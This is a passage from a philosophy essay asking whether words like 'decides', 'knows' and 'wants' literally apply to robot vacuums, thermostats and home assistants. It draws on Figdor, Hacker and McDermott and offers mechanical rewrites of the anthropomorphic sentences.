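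A critic can object that a pendulum and an electrical circuit may obey the same equation even though nothing in the circuit swings. Figdor can reasonably reply that both literally *oscillate*. A shared model supports literal use of a word that means no more than the model describes. The disagreement is then over whether "decide" is like "oscillate" or like "swing". If deciding is settling on one option as evidence accumulates, the vacuum decides, but if it also involves being able to reconsider, the model leaves out part of what the word means.

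Figdor reaches her view by eliminating the alternatives. She argues that calling the new uses metaphors assumes without proof that the words' meaning excludes non-humans. In *4. The Technical View, and Summing Up*, she considers a stronger rival view, that the words are literal but refer to something different in non-humans, either mere behaviour or a weaker version of the human capacity. She replies that nobody has found a principled way to make this distinction without assuming that the human version is the real one.

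A review of *Pieces of Mind* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* points out a possibility that the book misses. A capacity might be similar to the human one without being the same or a lesser version of it. This is very close to the analogy of proportion. For example, a set point can do part of what a purpose does without being a weaker kind of purpose.

Her argument applies to household devices only indirectly. She restricts it to living things, but writes that this restriction is a matter of evidence and may be temporary, given advances in AI. She defends the language of peer-reviewed science, where a word helps to build and test a model, and leaves popular writing aside. An engineer who fits the drift-diffusion model to a robot could therefore appeal to her argument, but an advertiser who says that a home acts on its owner's behalf could not.

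Definitions can also make it easy to read "acts" literally. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defines beliefs as representations of how things are, and desires as representations of a target state or rankings of such states. It concludes that there are good reasons to credit many AI systems with both. Most of the disagreement is now about what counts as a representation. Unless the term requires more than a fixed thermostat has, even that device would have a belief and a desire, much as McCarthy proposed.

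Whether a home assistant literally acts depends on the theory of belief. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) examines language agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan and act. They can have beliefs if a belief is a disposition to behave and reason in certain ways, or if it is a stored sentence in a language of thought, since their language of thought is English. They may not have beliefs if a belief is whatever plays the role that psychology discovers in humans, because language agents are built so differently inside. Anandi Hattiangadi, another speaker at the symposium in Facal's report, holds that language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions and reproduce patterns in linguistic data. That explains where their sentences come from, but it rules out beliefs only if a theory of belief makes that origin relevant.

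### Words for living creatures

The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker would reject the whole discussion so far. *Do Brains Think?* explains their argument that neuroscientists talk nonsense when they write that a brain believes or decides, because these words apply only to a whole person or animal. Bennett and Hacker call this mistake the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes. They rely on Wittgenstein's remark that people can say only of a living human being, and what behaves like one, that it sees, is deaf or is conscious.

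For Wittgenstein, whether a creature can be said to feel pain depends on whether it makes sense to speak of it showing pain, even if it shows none at the time. In *‘Only of a Human Being and What Behaves like a Human Being …’* (2024), Hacker considers a patient whom a drug has paralysed before surgery and who may still feel pain. It makes sense to speak of this patient showing pain, but not of a thermostat doing so, because nobody could say what would count as a thermostat wincing.

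This is a strong case against saying that devices feel, but "acts" is not on Wittgenstein's list. A vacuum can search for its dock, fail to find it and try elsewhere, and anyone can observe this behaviour. The ordinary use of psychological words has never been confined to human beings either. *Cognition beyond the human domain* (García Rodríguez, 2020) includes whales, birds and great apes in their usual range.

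People can also tell when such sentences are false, which counts against the charge that they are nonsense. If a robot with a full battery is moving away from its dock, "it wants to recharge" is false, and a meaningless sentence could not be false. Hacker could plausibly reply that owners understand the sentence in some secondary sense, but he would then be conceding that it has a meaning, as a metaphor or an analogy.

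The warning about parts and wholes applies better to the home assistant. "The language model turned off the lights" credits one component with something that also required a microphone and a switch. Figdor doubts that there is a general rule here, because activities do not divide into parts the way objects do. A part of a rotating wheel also rotates, but a part of an assistant that turns off the lights does not generally turn off the lights, so we have to check each verb separately.

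### What a name proves

Programmers face a version of this problem when they name parts of a program. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott attacked "wishful mnemonics" such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes his advice to call the main loop "G0034" instead and see whether anyone still believes that it understands something. She finds the same habit in later work, such as a researcher's remark that the Go program AlphaGo "thought it would win" only towards the end of a game. She argues that experts may mean this as shorthand, but that it can mislead the public and shape how the experts themselves think.

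One program McDermott criticized represented happiness by linking a label HAPPINESS to a label STATE-OF-MIND. *Truly Part of You* points out that the HAPPINESS label contains nothing except its name. If someone renames STATE-OF-MIND to G1073, nothing is left to connect the program with minds.

Suppose engineers apply McDermott's test to a robot vacuum's map by renaming the entry DOOR_SHUT as G0034. The robot still sets the entry when its sensors detect no opening, and still skips the bedroom when the entry is set. An engineer who had never seen the old name could work out from this behaviour what the entry was for. The test therefore removes any support a claim gets from a name, but leaves any support it gets from how the program works. The word "wants" in Google's message that a thermostat "wants to adjust your schedule" is no evidence that the thermostat wants anything, though the learning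 that prompts the message may be some evidence.

### Rewriting the sentence about the vacuum

The same approach works on a whole sentence. "The vacuum decided to skip the bedroom because it knew the door was shut" might become, on a day when the door really was shut:

*The vacuum's sensors had detected no opening at the bedroom door, so its program had stored the value "closed" for that door. When the program next computed a route through the rooms on its cleaning list, it found none to the bedroom, and it sent the wheels to the next room.*

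The new version keeps the effect, the cause and the match between the entry and the door. The words "cleaning list" also preserve the goal, without which there would be nothing to skip.

Replacing the statement that a robot "acts" with a description of what its sensors and software did loses the generality that makes Dennett's intentional stance useful for prediction. The original statement could also be true of a robot with different sensors and software, whereas the replacement describes one machine on one run. But saying that a robot acts can also lead people to make predictions that turn out to be wrong.

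| Word | What the mechanical version keeps | Wrong prediction the word invites |
|---|---|---|
| "decided" | A different entry would have led to a different route | The robot could have reconsidered, or someone could have talked it round |
| "skip" | The bedroom was on the list | The robot will make up for the missed room later, even if no rule tells it to |
| "because" | The entry changed the route | The robot could give this as its reason |
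| "knew" | The entry was correct, and the sensors had produced it | The robot will realise when somebody opens the door |

Tore's vacuum is a counterexample to the last prediction because it kept treating an open door as shut. The prediction about "skip" fails because the robot need not have a plan in Bratman's sense. Such a plan would make it look for another time to clean the room.

People can in principle be described mechanically too. If a cleaner called Maria skips the bedroom because she knows the door is shut, somebody who understood her brain well enough could describe the episode without mentioning knowledge. This would not make "Maria knew" a metaphor. Most of the predictions in the table hold for her, since she can explain herself, change her mind and come back when the door opens. A mechanical description is therefore informative only when someone also checks which of the original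 word's ordinary implications hold.

A middle version works better than either extreme: "The vacuum left out the bedroom because its map showed the door as shut." It still implies that the bedroom was part of the job and that the vacuum skipped it because of the map entry. It drops "decided" and "knew", which caused most of the false expectations, and it remains true in Tore's case, where the map was wrong.

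Replacing "knows" is harder when the device talks. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends writing that an AI system's output contains the answer, instead of that the system knows it. But if a home assistant replied that the bedroom door was open or shut, its output would contain the right answer without telling the owner which it was. "The assistant reported that the door was shut, after reading the door sensor" keeps the connection between the answer and the door, which made "knows" tempting, and an owner can check it in the log.
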